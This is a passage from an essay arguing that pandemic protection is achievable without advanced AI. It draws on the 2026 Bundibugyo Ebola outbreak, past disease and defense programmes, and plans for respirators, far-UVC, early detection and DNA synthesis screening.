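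The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus. Victor Dzau, a co-chair of the G20 panel, wrote in a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine that existing tests failed to detect it, which let the outbreak grow unnoticed for some time. There was also no vaccine for it, since the licensed one is for the common Zaire strain. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, point out that scientists had identified the virus in 2007 and had the technology to make a vaccine, but nobody had invested in one. The obstacle was funding, because such a vaccine has no paying customers and governments did not pay for it either.

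Aid cuts probably made things worse. YAC News' *Ebola is out of control in Congo after Trump's USAID cuts* (2026) cites experts who say that the cuts weakened early warning and the transport of samples to laboratories. It is hard to know how much delay this caused, since the tests would have missed the virus anyway. Help also came late, according to allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026), an analysis by an epidemiologist who worked on the West African epidemic. In August, WHO (2026) and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, were still asking for faster delivery of resources to affected communities.

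Other failures had little to do with money. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* that WHO regards armed conflict as one of the biggest obstacles to the Ebola response. Frightened people avoid health workers or flee, and some carry the virus with them. In *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, Gambino and Nabunya (2026) blame a combination of the conflict, the lack of a vaccine, weak health care and the aid cuts.

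An earlier outbreak helps separate these causes. From 2018 to 2020, the Zaire strain spread through much of the same region, also during armed conflict, but health workers had a vaccine. That outbreak infected about 3,500 people in nearly two years. Less than seven months after officials recognised the present one, it had infected more than three times as many. Conflict can prolong an outbreak, but it doesn't explain most of the difference in size. The lack of a vaccine and tests and the weakened aid system are more likely explanations, though the viruses also differ and the fighting may be worse this time.

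Some of the response has worked. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations created after the West African epidemic, was looking for candidate vaccines within weeks, and by November two more candidates were about to join a trial. Health workers have been checking on 79 to 84% of patients' known contacts each week, which is below the 95% target but high for a war zone.

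Africa CDC and WHO estimate that the rest of the response across the continent will cost $1.58 billion from November 2026 to May 2027, nearly twice what the Pandemic Fund awarded in its first two years of grants. The Pandemic Agreement would have made little difference so far, because it would have companies donate 10% of their vaccine, and no vaccine exists.

This outbreak would probably have been much smaller if tests and a vaccine had been ready in advance, and neither required more powerful AI. Money would not have stopped the fighting, but the fighting would also have delayed an AI-designed vaccine. An engineered pandemic might be harder to contain than Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids. An airborne germ would leave far less time to correct the same mistakes.

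### Whether the target was right

Von Agris and colleagues argue that the panels ask for too much. They calculate that acute outbreaks killed an average of about 19,000 people a year in the half century before COVID-19, adjusted for today's larger population. Malaria kills more than 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis about 1.2 million. Malaria programmes receive about $3.9 billion a year. Given these figures, spending more than $30 billion a year on outbreaks looks badly out of proportion.

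The G20 panel relies instead on an estimate by the economist Rachel Glennerster and colleagues, who put the average cost of future pandemics at about $712 billion a year. They started from how often epidemics of various sizes occurred between 1600 and 1945. They valued each life lost at $1.3 million, then added lost economic output and lost schooling, based partly on COVID-19.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. If each death counts as a loss of $1.3 million, what share of the yearly loss would a $34 billion programme have to prevent to cover its cost?

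| Assumption | Average yearly loss | Share to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 deaths a year | $25 billion | more than all of it |
| The same, plus a pandemic like COVID-19 every 129 years | $151 billion | 23% |
| Glennerster's estimate, with lost output and schooling | $712 billion | 5% |

The figure of 129 years comes from the historical model that Glennerster's group used, and the middle row uses the estimate of 12.5 million COVID-19 deaths that von Agris and colleagues quote. Adding COVID-19 alone multiplies the average death toll by six. The average of 19,000 also depends on where the half century starts. It implies fewer than a million deaths in 50 years, so it must leave out the 1968–69 flu pandemic, which the group says killed just over a million people. Preparedness is mainly insurance against rare, very large events, so an average that leaves them out can't show whether preparedness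 is worth funding.

The group is more persuasive on other points. Laboratories now detect many outbreaks that nobody would have noticed in 1970, so a rising count of outbreaks doesn't prove that the danger is rising. In its first report, the G20 panel promised a return of 300 to one by assuming that preparedness would prevent nearly all the cost of a pandemic. Some of the cost of COVID-19 came from lockdowns and school closures, and governments might respond differently next time. A poor country that spends 0.2% of its GDP on future pandemics has less to spend on the diseases killing its people now.

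Its other objections are weaker. The group objects that epidemics before 1945 happened without antibiotics, but antibiotics don't act on viruses, and COVID-19 killed millions of people despite modern medicine. It also doubts that COVID-19 vaccines saved many lives, partly because the original trials found no drop in deaths from all causes. Those trials recorded too few deaths to show one, and much larger later studies found that the vaccines greatly reduced COVID-19 deaths. The research was supported by the Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that campaigned against lockdowns, which is a reason to check the arithmetic but not to dismiss it.

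If REPPARE is even partly right, some of the "underinvestment" is a shortfall against a target that was set too high, and governments that declined to pay were setting reasonable priorities. This would weaken the argument that pandemic protection requires AI, because missing such a target doesn't show that adequate protection is out of reach. Someone worried about engineered pandemics can fairly object that past death counts are a poor guide to pathogens nobody has made yet, and that spending is too low whatever the history of natural outbreaks. But the panels' estimates also rest mainly on natural outbreaks, so $34 billion a year is not a reliable estimate of what protection from an engineered pathogen would cost.

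### Acting without a global agreement

A World Bank volume on pandemics discusses what countries can do when international cooperation is limited. This matters for the argument that AI is necessary, because pandemic protection doesn't have to wait for an international agreement. A country can improve its own laboratories, stockpile equipment and pay for its own surveillance without anyone else's consent.

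Groups of neighbouring countries can do more. In the Americas, governments have long bought vaccines together through a regional fund at lower prices. The African Union approved a framework for its own epidemics fund in February 2025, three years after its leaders agreed to create one, and still had to raise the money.

The governments with the highest risk of outbreaks are often the least able to respond on their own. According to the Independent Panel, about 3 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing debt than on health or education. Congo could not have paid for a Bundibugyo vaccine by itself, but any one of several rich governments could have, without a treaty and without waiting for the others.

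## Disease programs that governments did pay for

Governments have paid for disease programmes that cost far more than a Bundibugyo vaccine would have. They wiped out smallpox, put about 20 million people with HIV on treatment, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Anyone who thinks politics rules out pandemic protection has to explain why these cases were different.

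### Smallpox

The main form of smallpox killed nearly a third of the people who caught it. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that WHO eradicate the disease. Its members agreed the following year but hardly funded the work for the next seven years. Vaccinating everyone in the affected countries would have cost about $98 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, but the programme spent around $0.5 million a year. The history magazine *Origins* puts the programme's budget at $100,000 a year. For several years, one medical officer and a secretary were the only full-time staff at headquarters. WHO's director-general regularly told members that the programme needed more money, and they regularly called for more funding without providing it.

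The United States was then backing a rival malaria campaign, which cost more than $2 billion and failed, according to Disease Control Priorities. By 1965 that failure was becoming obvious, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that President Lyndon Johnson wanted to show that his country could cooperate, so he promised to help end smallpox within a decade. WHO set up a separate smallpox unit of about ten people, led by the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, and opened a dedicated fund. Even so, the larger programme passed by only two votes, according to Origins.

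The intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox began in January 1967, when the disease was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year. Health workers first tried to vaccinate whole populations. Later they searched villages and markets for cases, isolated the sick and vaccinated everyone nearby, which meant they no longer had to reach everybody. A new forked needle cost half a cent and let each vial of vaccine protect four times as many people. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

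Smallpox eradication cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or $300 million in total (roughly $2 billion at today's prices). The affected countries paid two thirds. The United States contributed $32 million and the Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. By Ken Alibek's account, the Soviet weapons programme was stockpiling the virus during part of that period.

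CSIS also reports that the United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year to keep smallpox out. Ending that spending recovered the US contribution in about two years, and would have recovered the foreign donors' entire $98 million within seven if the United States had paid it all. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) estimates that the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the cost. He argues that, in theory, countries should not hold back from such a project in the hope that others will pay, but that in practice the money was hard to raise and success "was not inevitable". By 1967 governments were paying for eradication with essentially the same vaccine as in 1964, when an observer could have cited the budget as proof that they never would.

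A pessimist can reply that smallpox was an unusually easy target. *The cost of disease eradication. Smallpox and bovine tuberculosis* (1999) attributes the success partly to an effective vaccine and to the lack of any animal host or symptomless carriers. A campaign against an engineered germ might have none of these advantages. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign succeeded. The polio campaign began in 1988 and was meant to finish by 2000. It has cut cases by 99.9% and spent more than $18 billion, but it is still going.

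This is a good reason not to expect equally complete success against other germs, but it gives little reason to think that governments won't pay, since they spent far more on malaria and polio than on smallpox. A more relevant difference is that countries could stop vaccinating and keep the savings once smallpox was gone, whereas a government that prepares for new germs has to keep paying indefinitely.

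### PEPFAR

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), the American programme against HIV abroad, has run for more than 20 years and has no end date. President George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, and Congress authorised it within months. Its yearly funding grew from $1.9 billion in 2004 to $6 billion in 2026 and has totalled more than $130 billion, according to KFF's *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026). The programme estimates that it has saved 26 million lives, which works out at about $5,000 each. In 2024 it supported treatment for 20.6 million people.

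The law put one official, the Global AIDS Coordinator, in charge of HIV work across all the agencies involved. Congress renewed the law under Bush, Obama and Trump, but funding has not kept up with inflation. Funding for PEPFAR's own country programmes, excluding contributions to international bodies, peaked at $5 billion in 2010 and is $4.7 billion in 2026. Prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the money now buys nearly 40% less.

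Bipartisan support for PEPFAR was weakening before Trump's second term. Some conservatives came to believe that the programme promoted abortion, and in 2024 Congress renewed the law for only one year. The Heritage Foundation's *PEPFAR* (2025) describes the programme as having become a left-wing entitlement. When the renewal expired in March 2025, eight temporary provisions lapsed, but the rest of the law is permanent.

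The administration's actions did more damage. In January 2025 it froze foreign aid and ordered work to stop, then allowed a limited set of services it considered life-saving. It also dissolved USAID, which had run more of PEPFAR than any other agency. Congress continued to defend PEPFAR's funding. In July 2025 it got PEPFAR removed from a package of spending cancellations, according to Johnson (2025) in *Global Health Update*. It then provided nearly as much for 2026 as for the year before, although the administration had asked for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*.

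But Congress could not make the administration spend at the old rate. American payments for HIV work abroad fell from $6.7 billion in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *KFF-UNAIDS report shows sharp drop in funding for the HIV response* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) describes "massive unspent Congressional funds" under the strategy the administration adopted in September 2025. For 2027, a House bill would cut the country programmes by 8% (George W. Bush Institute, *Global Health Update*, 2026).

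Under the new strategy, governments that receive American help sign agreements to take over more of the cost. Bass (2026), in *World AIDS Day*, counts 36 agreements and more than $15 billion in American commitments. The United States planned to keep paying in full for supplies and frontline health workers in 2026, and to pay less after that. Kenny (2026), in *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements*, agrees that countries should pay for their own health services where they can. He thinks the poorest will need longer to do so than the agreements allow, and that many countries signed "under financial duress".

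The effects are hard to measure because, as Bass reports, the State Department has released only three months of programme data since 2025. Those figures show that the number of people on treatment held steady, while testing, new patients and preventive drugs fell sharply. The AIDS research foundation amfAR found "not a collapse but a narrowing" of services in a survey that Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) covered. The State Department says the programme now works better and costs less.

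A pessimist would reply that PEPFAR treated people who were already ill, and the changes since 2025 support this. The administration's list of permitted services kept treatment but dropped preventive drugs for everyone except pregnant and breastfeeding women. People whom prevention would have protected rarely know it, so they are less likely to complain than patients who lose their pills. The administration has since promised a long-acting preventive injection to as many as 3 million people by 2028, so it will pay for some prevention, at least when there is a new product to distribute.

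PEPFAR shows that Congress can fund a disease programme for decades and defend it against a president, but also that a president can weaken the programme while the law and most of its funding remain in place.

### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. The health and defense departments ran it jointly, aiming to get COVID-19 vaccines to Americans within months. A company normally tests a vaccine in small trials, then in large ones, and only then pays for mass production, because a failure at one stage would waste any money already spent on the next. Warp Speed paid for large trials and production at the same time and accepted that some of the money would be lost. The government signed production contracts for six vaccines between July and November 2020, before the American drug regulator had authorised any of them, according to GAO, the audit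 office of Congress.

Backing several vaccines made total failure much less likely. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, backing one would leave a 50% risk of having none, and backing six would reduce that risk to less than 2% (0.5^6). The real risk was higher, because all six targeted the same viral protein and could have failed together. By March 2021 the regulator had authorised three of them.

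The first vaccine arrived in December 2020, after 314 days of design and testing. Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit, because Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed the vaccine without the program's research money, though an advance order worth nearly $2 billion reduced their risk. According to WGCU (2021), this contract required so little reporting that officials didn't know how many doses to expect. Moderna, whose vaccine followed a week later, relied much more on government money for its trials and production.

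Estimates of the cost vary with their date and what they include. GAO's *The Funding* found that the two departments had committed at least $20 billion by March 14, 2021. A Reuters report in Rappler later put the investment at more than $30 billion, including purchases. The White House estimated that the pandemic cost $16 trillion, which is about $22 billion a day if spread over two years. A programme that shortened the pandemic by two days would therefore have paid for itself.

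A pessimist would say that panic drove the spending on Operation Warp Speed. Nearly 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 before the first vaccine was authorised. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the program's joint office later closed and handed its work to the health department. In 2025, Trump's own health secretary cancelled 22 projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the program's best-known vaccines.

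Some of the research behind the vaccine, however, predated the pandemic. The White House credited nearly 20 years of federally funded coronavirus research, prompted by the outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. Those two outbreaks killed fewer than 2,000 people by its count, none of them in the United States. Alondra Nelson, then acting head of the White House science office, added in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at White House Summit* (2022) that the Defense Department had given mRNA vaccines their start almost a decade before. Without that research, $20 billion would probably not have bought a vaccine in 2020. The government had spent steadily on a danger that had not yet struck the country, though far less than it later spent on the emergency programme.

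### Missile defense

Taken as a whole, though, none of the three programmes was steady spending against a future danger. Smallpox and HIV were killing people every day, and COVID-19 had already closed much of the United States when Warp Speed began. The United States had no smallpox in the 1960s, so it was partly paying to keep the disease out, but it could see the disease in other countries.

Missile defense is a better test. Nobody has fired a nuclear missile at the United States, but presidents of both parties have paid for defenses against one since Ronald Reagan made them a priority in 1983.

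The White House's 2021 figure of $20 billion a year for missile defense is well out of date. The administration has requested $52.8 billion for 2027, 32% more than the roughly $40 billion it requested for 2026, according to Shephard Media's *US seeks 32% boost for missile defence budget*. Congress may not provide all of it. The administration wants $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, a planned shield over the whole country, but only about $400 million of that is in the ordinary defense budget, and the other $17.1 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, according to Federal News Network's *White House seeks $17.5 billion for Golden Dome* (2026). Democrats relied on the same procedure for pandemic funding in 2021 and lost the money. An expert told Defense One (2026) that Golden Dome is on "unstable footing".

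Some of the spending also pays for defense against attacks that are already happening. Short-range missiles are common in current wars, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Budget Request Is Higher Than It Seems* suggests that part of the increase may replace interceptors used in the Iran War. The budget of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops many of these systems, is a more conservative measure of steady spending. Military Times reports that it has stayed at about $10 billion a year, though it also covers some defenses against shorter-range missiles.

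Governments will therefore pay every year for protection against a catastrophe that has never happened, even when the protection is doubtful. The interceptors that guard American territory against long-range missiles have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests, and a large Russian attack would overwhelm them.

Missile defense has political advantages over pandemic defense. Missiles belong to named enemies, and the companies that build interceptors employ people in many congressional districts and lobby for the next contract. Missile defense is also a small part of a defense budget that Congress passes in some form every year. These advantages explain why one danger gets more money than another, but they don't show that pandemic protection without AI is unachievable. Some of them could also apply to disease, since an engineered pandemic could be an enemy's attack and vaccine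 factories employ people too.

The gap between biodefense and missile defense spending is also smaller than the comparison suggests. Ordinary biodefense spending, broadly counted, was $12.1 billion in 2022, more than half the White House's figure for missile defense. The dispute is therefore over how much to spend and on what.

### What made the money available

| | Smallpox | PEPFAR | Warp Speed | Missile defense |
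|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | yes | yes | yes | none from a nuclear missile |
| Product to buy | vaccine | HIV drugs | vaccines | interceptors |
| Responsible body | WHO's smallpox unit | Global AIDS Coordinator | joint health and defense office | Defense Department |
| Champion in power | Johnson, Soviet government | Bush | Trump | Reagan and later presidents |
| End date | ten years | none | months | none |

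Visible victims help a program keep its funding, but missile defense has kept its funding without them. An end date doesn't seem necessary either, since PEPFAR and missile defense have none. All four programs had something definite to buy, a body whose job was to buy it, and a head of government who wanted it done. At the start, the chemical weapons inspectorate had a similarly definite task, with declared stockpiles to destroy.

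A list of successes can't show that these conditions caused the funding, because programmes that failed to get money may have met them too. The early history of smallpox eradication is better evidence. Between 1959 and 1966, smallpox had many victims, a good vaccine existed, and nearly every government had endorsed eradication. But the programme got almost no money until it had both a strong office and American backing. The 2021 pandemic plan had plenty to buy and proposed a single office like Warp Speed's, but the president gave up the money when he had to choose between priorities.

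Pandemic protection could meet the same conditions. Vaccines and tests are products, and Congress can create an office and give it a budget. A committed president is harder to secure, and PEPFAR shows how much a program can lose when a later president is hostile. Missile defense has been safer because a large department considers it part of its core mission and requests money for it every year, whoever is president. But American biodefense is spread across many agencies, most of which have higher priorities.

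Giving the whole task to the Defense Department would have two drawbacks. Military planners worry most about what an enemy might use against soldiers, which could lead them to focus on anthrax again. Other governments would also find it harder to believe that a large military germ laboratory was purely defensive, especially under a treaty without inspections. A civilian agency with its own long-term budget would avoid both problems, but it would have to build the support in Congress that the Defense Department already has.

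## Masks, clean air, early detection and DNA screening

Some protection against pandemics costs so little that it might not need a powerful department to defend its budget. A government can buy a rubber mask with good filters for every nurse and power station worker without a treaty or a new medicine. These masks are pathogen-agnostic, meaning that they work without anyone knowing which germ is coming, even if it is new. Clean indoor air and genetic sequencing that detects unfamiliar germs are also pathogen-agnostic. Checks on who buys synthetic DNA make an engineered germ harder to build, and a country can also introduce them by itself.

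### Three plans that combine these measures

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected advances in biology to give thousands of people the power to start a pandemic. His *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposed keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from people who might misuse them, partly by screening DNA orders. It also called for an early-warning system for anything that spreads exponentially, protective equipment for essential workers, and buildings designed to limit the spread of germs.

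Esvelt doubted that vaccines would arrive in time, even if researchers met the White House's 100-day target. He pointed out that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half of those in Europe.

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and a fourth author, describes two ways a pandemic could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a lethal and very contagious germ frightens essential workers into staying at home, and basic services break down. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus infects most of humanity before anyone notices and does its harm years later, as HIV does. Gopal and colleagues argue that fast vaccines and ordinary disposable masks would fail against both. Workers in a Wildfire pandemic need equipment they trust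 enough to go to work in, while the main need in a Stealth pandemic is early warning.

The most recent plan is also the cheapest. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He presented his plan in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours and in an article, *The four pillars* (2025). The first three pillars, protective equipment, protected buildings and detection, are meant to keep society running until researchers have developed the fourth, medical countermeasures. He thinks the first three could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

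His itemised figures total about $720 million over two years: up to $500 million for respirators, $20 million for work on buildings and $200 million for detection. But those respirators would cover only American workers. Protecting a billion essential workers worldwide would cost about $10 billion, even at the low price he hopes for.

Amodei worries that germs spread by themselves while defenders have to organise. Snyder-Beattie accepts that an attacker has the advantage against a single target. He told 80,000 Hours that if both sides could release whatever they liked into a box with one person inside, the attacker would probably win. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only one, the defender can wall off the others. A germ has to enter a body to do harm, and redesigning it does not help it get through a wall or a good filter. This answers the claim that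 protection is technically impossible better than any list of vaccines, though the defence works only if people have the walls and filters ready when they need them.

### Respirators for essential workers

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable silicone or rubber mask that seals against the face and draws air through replaceable filters. The type Snyder-Beattie favours has a protection factor of about 100, so it lets in about 1% of the particles outside. If two people both wear one that also filters exhaled air, the particles passing between them fall to 1% of 1%, or one part in 10,000. He believes this would stop even measles. The figure depends on a good seal on both faces, and a model that releases breath through an unfiltered valve would not achieve it.

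Disposable N95 masks have a protection factor of 10 to 100. *The four pillars* puts their cost at 25 to 50 cents a day, or $45 to $90 over six months. A reusable respirator costs $20 to $80 and lasts six months on one set of filters. The saving is modest at current prices, and the respirator's main advantages are a better seal and easier storage, since it takes up less warehouse space. Powered respirators, which use a battery and a pump to supply filtered air, have a protection factor of about 10,000 but cost $600 to $2,500.

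Esvelt had wanted something better than any mask on sale in 2022. It would be comfortable, even stylish, leave most of the face visible, and still work if the wearer put it on badly. Nobody had developed such equipment yet, but he estimated that stockpiling and distributing it would cost less than $300 a person. Snyder-Beattie favors a less comfortable product that factories already make.

He cites studies suggesting that the United States would need to protect between 12 and 45 million workers to prevent its infrastructure from collapsing. Esvelt's count by occupation falls within that range. Food, water, distribution, energy and policing account for 4.6% of the American population, and health care and critical manufacturing raise the share to just over 10%, or about 35 million people. The cost is the number of workers multiplied by the price of a respirator:

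| Who gets a respirator | Price each | Total | Per year over a ten-year shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million workers | $50 | $600 million | $60 million |
| 40 million workers | $50 | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 40 million workers | $10 | $400 million | $40 million |
| All 340 million Americans | $10 | $3.4 billion | $340 million |

A respirator costs roughly $50 today. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that cheaper silicone, a simpler design and mass production can bring the price down to $10. His target of 30 million respirators for less than $500 million requires a price below $17. The table leaves out the cost of warehouses, delivery and spare filters for a pandemic lasting longer than six months. Even so, respirators for 40 million workers at today's price would cost about a fifth of the Strategic National Stockpile's 2026 budget each year.

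Stockpiles expire, and governments forget to replace them. But Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the main problem with the federal stockpile's N95 masks when COVID-19 arrived was that there were too few, correcting his earlier statement that they had been too old to use. His article gives a respirator's shelf life as more than ten years. In the interview he said 20 years, and added that more tests would be good. A long shelf life suits a government that pays attention to pandemics only once a decade, because respirators bought after one outbreak may still be usable in the next.

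People may also refuse to wear respirators. Health workers dislike them because they look frightening, muffle speech and collect moisture inside. Beards spoil the seal. Snyder-Beattie expects people to put up with this if infection means almost certain death. He thinks COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill a great many people but not to make everyone careful. That is plausible, but it leaves a gap in the plan, since a germ several times as deadly as COVID-19 could kill tens of millions while many others still refused to wear a mask.

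In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie was setting up a non-profit to manufacture and distribute respirators, and was still looking for somebody to run it. BARDA, an American government agency, had already paid for research behind the model he showed in the interview. This history differs from the decades of failed talks on weapons inspections because the product already exists and the missing step is a large order.

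### Cleaner air indoors

Clean air protects people who refuse to wear masks or do not know they are in danger. In a room where the air mixes evenly, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour, so going from two to 20 would cut it by 90%. Aircraft exceed 20 while their ventilation is running, and according to GCSP's paper, they were considerably safer from COVID-19 than other indoor spaces. But Esvelt judged that raising ordinary buildings to that standard would be expensive and often noisy.

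He preferred far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), which has a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet damages skin and eyes. Proteins absorb far-UVC so strongly that it hardly gets past the outer layer of the skin or the eye's tear film, but germs are too small to have such a protective layer.

Whether far-UVC can protect people in the same room depends largely on how much of it they can safely receive. By Esvelt's figures, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90% of the infectious germs in the air or on a surface. Of the two main bodies that set exposure limits, the American one allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre on the skin per day in 2022, and the international one allowed only 23. A lamp that spreads its dose evenly over an eight-hour day would remove 90% of airborne germs in one or two minutes at the higher limit. At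 the lower limit it would take 20 to 40 minutes, which is too slow to protect someone in a conversation.

The safety studies available in 2022 were encouraging but few. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of exposure to the lamps' light, and a very high dose only slightly bronzed human skin. The lamps can also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. Researchers had shown that the light kills germs but had not tested whether it reduces infections among people. Esvelt proposed fitting lamps at many sites of one organisation, switching on a random half of them and testing the occupants for a year.

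Cost was another obstacle. Far-UVC lamps for 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year at 2022 prices, while common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 a year per worker. If ten people work in that space, their infections cost $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of them to pay for themselves at the lower price, and all of them at the higher price. Few employers would buy lamps on those terms. Light-emitting diodes could be much cheaper, but their efficiency would first have to improve at least fiftyfold. Of the measures in these plans, indoor far-UVC had the most unanswered technical questions. Larger research budgets could answer them, but the answers might not be favourable.

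Snyder-Beattie wants something that would work in an emergency before such lamps are common. The hardest case he considers is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Because they could also persist in soil and dust, keeping away from other people would not be enough, and everyone would need a clean place to eat and sleep.

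One of Snyder-Beattie's suggestions is to fill buildings with an invisible vapour of triethylene glycol, a relative of the liquid in theatre fog machines. The gas industry uses so much of it that American factories already make enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space. Studies in the 1940s, including some in military barracks, found that it reduced germs in the air by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, where air keeps moving in and out. He considers the vapour extremely safe to breathe but wants more studies of long-term exposure.

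He also wants to find out whether ordinary people could turn a building into a rough clean room within two weeks, using household insulation as a filter and a furnace fan to push air through it. *The four pillars* calls this idea speculative and estimates that developing it would cost perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year.

### Finding germs that nobody is looking for

An ordinary test looks for a particular known germ, which is why existing tests missed the Bundibugyo virus when the 2026 Ebola outbreak began. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as airport sewage or swabs from travellers. Software then searches for fragments that become more common at an exponential rate or appear at several sites at once. Any germ that causes a pandemic has to spread in this way, even if nobody has symptoms yet. The method is less sensitive than a test for a known germ,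 so Esvelt would use sequencing to discover a threat and targeted tests to map its spread.

Snyder-Beattie's goal is for experts to recognise any new germ at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days and grow about a thousandfold. Experts therefore have to recognise the germ by the time about 0.1% of people, or 8 million worldwide, have caught it. A system ten times as sensitive would give only ten more days of warning. If infections doubled every ten days instead, detection at 0.1% would leave more than three months.

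A month is too short to manufacture and ship tens of millions of respirators, so an early-warning system is far more useful to a country that has already bought them.

Esvelt estimated in 2022 that sequencing wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at major airports might cost as little as tens of millions. Snyder-Beattie thinks a robust first version would cost less than about $100 million a year. The $3.1 billion for early warning in the White House's 2021 plan would have paid for at least three years of sequencing at the ports of entry, the most expensive of these options.

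So far there are pilot projects for early detection. In 2021 the CDC began collecting swabs from volunteers at American airports, mainly to find new variants of COVID-19. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, lists studies from 2024 and 2025 on sampling for stealthy threats and detecting viruses in indoor air. Such studies can show how much sequencing it takes to detect a rare virus, which largely determines the price of a full network.

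People also have to believe the alarm. Gopal and colleagues include "credibility" in their plan, meaning experts who can assess a threat and encourage people to act. In a Stealth pandemic, these experts would be asking a whole country to change its habits when hardly anyone was ill. Governments were slow to act in early 2020, even though people were already dying.

### Checking orders for DNA

Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of sequences from dangerous germs and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. American guidance also asks everyone involved to keep records when such sequences change hands, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains. The guidance recommends similar checks for benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

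DNA screening began without any law requiring it. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and companies responded by looking for ways to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the decades since as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government.

In April 2024 the Biden White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal money could buy DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that complied. Suppliers had to attest that they screened orders and customers, kept records and reported suspicious orders to the FBI, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to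 revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline by 15 months.

The new policy, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026, is stricter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test suppliers and their screening software, so the government no longer has to rely on companies' own assurances. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the other main changes. A benchtop machine must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

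The federal DNA screening policy covers only people and organisations that take federal research money. Private laboratories and companies can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and a later president can change the policy without asking Congress. NIST's duties also depend on available funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Esvelt welcomed the policy and hoped that companies would apply it to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that its rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back old ones. She regards screening as one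 tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Only Congress can extend the rules to the whole market. In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, and would check compliance through audits and adversarial tests. Congress has not passed it. NTI wants the sponsors of the bipartisan Senate and House bills to combine them and get a law passed early in the next Congress.

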